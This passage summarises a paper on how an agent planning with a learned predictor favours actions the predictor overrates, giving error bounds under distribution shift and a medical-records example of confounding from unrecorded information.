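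*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) points out that an agent that plans with the network's predictions chooses which predictions it relies on, and tends to choose actions whose results the network overrates. If training rarely included those actions, errors in predicting their results hardly affected the training loss. In the worst case, the extra error grows in proportion to κη/w, where κ is the largest ratio of how often the agent reaches a situation to how often that situation appears in the training data.

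Suwandi also bounds the error in a plan's predicted value under the mixture, for rewards that total between 0 and 1. If no situation is more than c times as common under the plan as in training, the error is at most √(ln 2 · cη / 2). With η = 0.01 and c = 10, the bound is 0.19. With c = 1,000, it is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible error.

The result assumes that whoever acted in the training data knew only what the data show, but people usually know more than they write down. A doctor's notes may record a treatment and its outcome but leave out how ill the patient looked. A network trained on such notes could predict that the treatment does harm because doctors gave it to the sickest patients, and an agent planning with that network would avoid the treatment.
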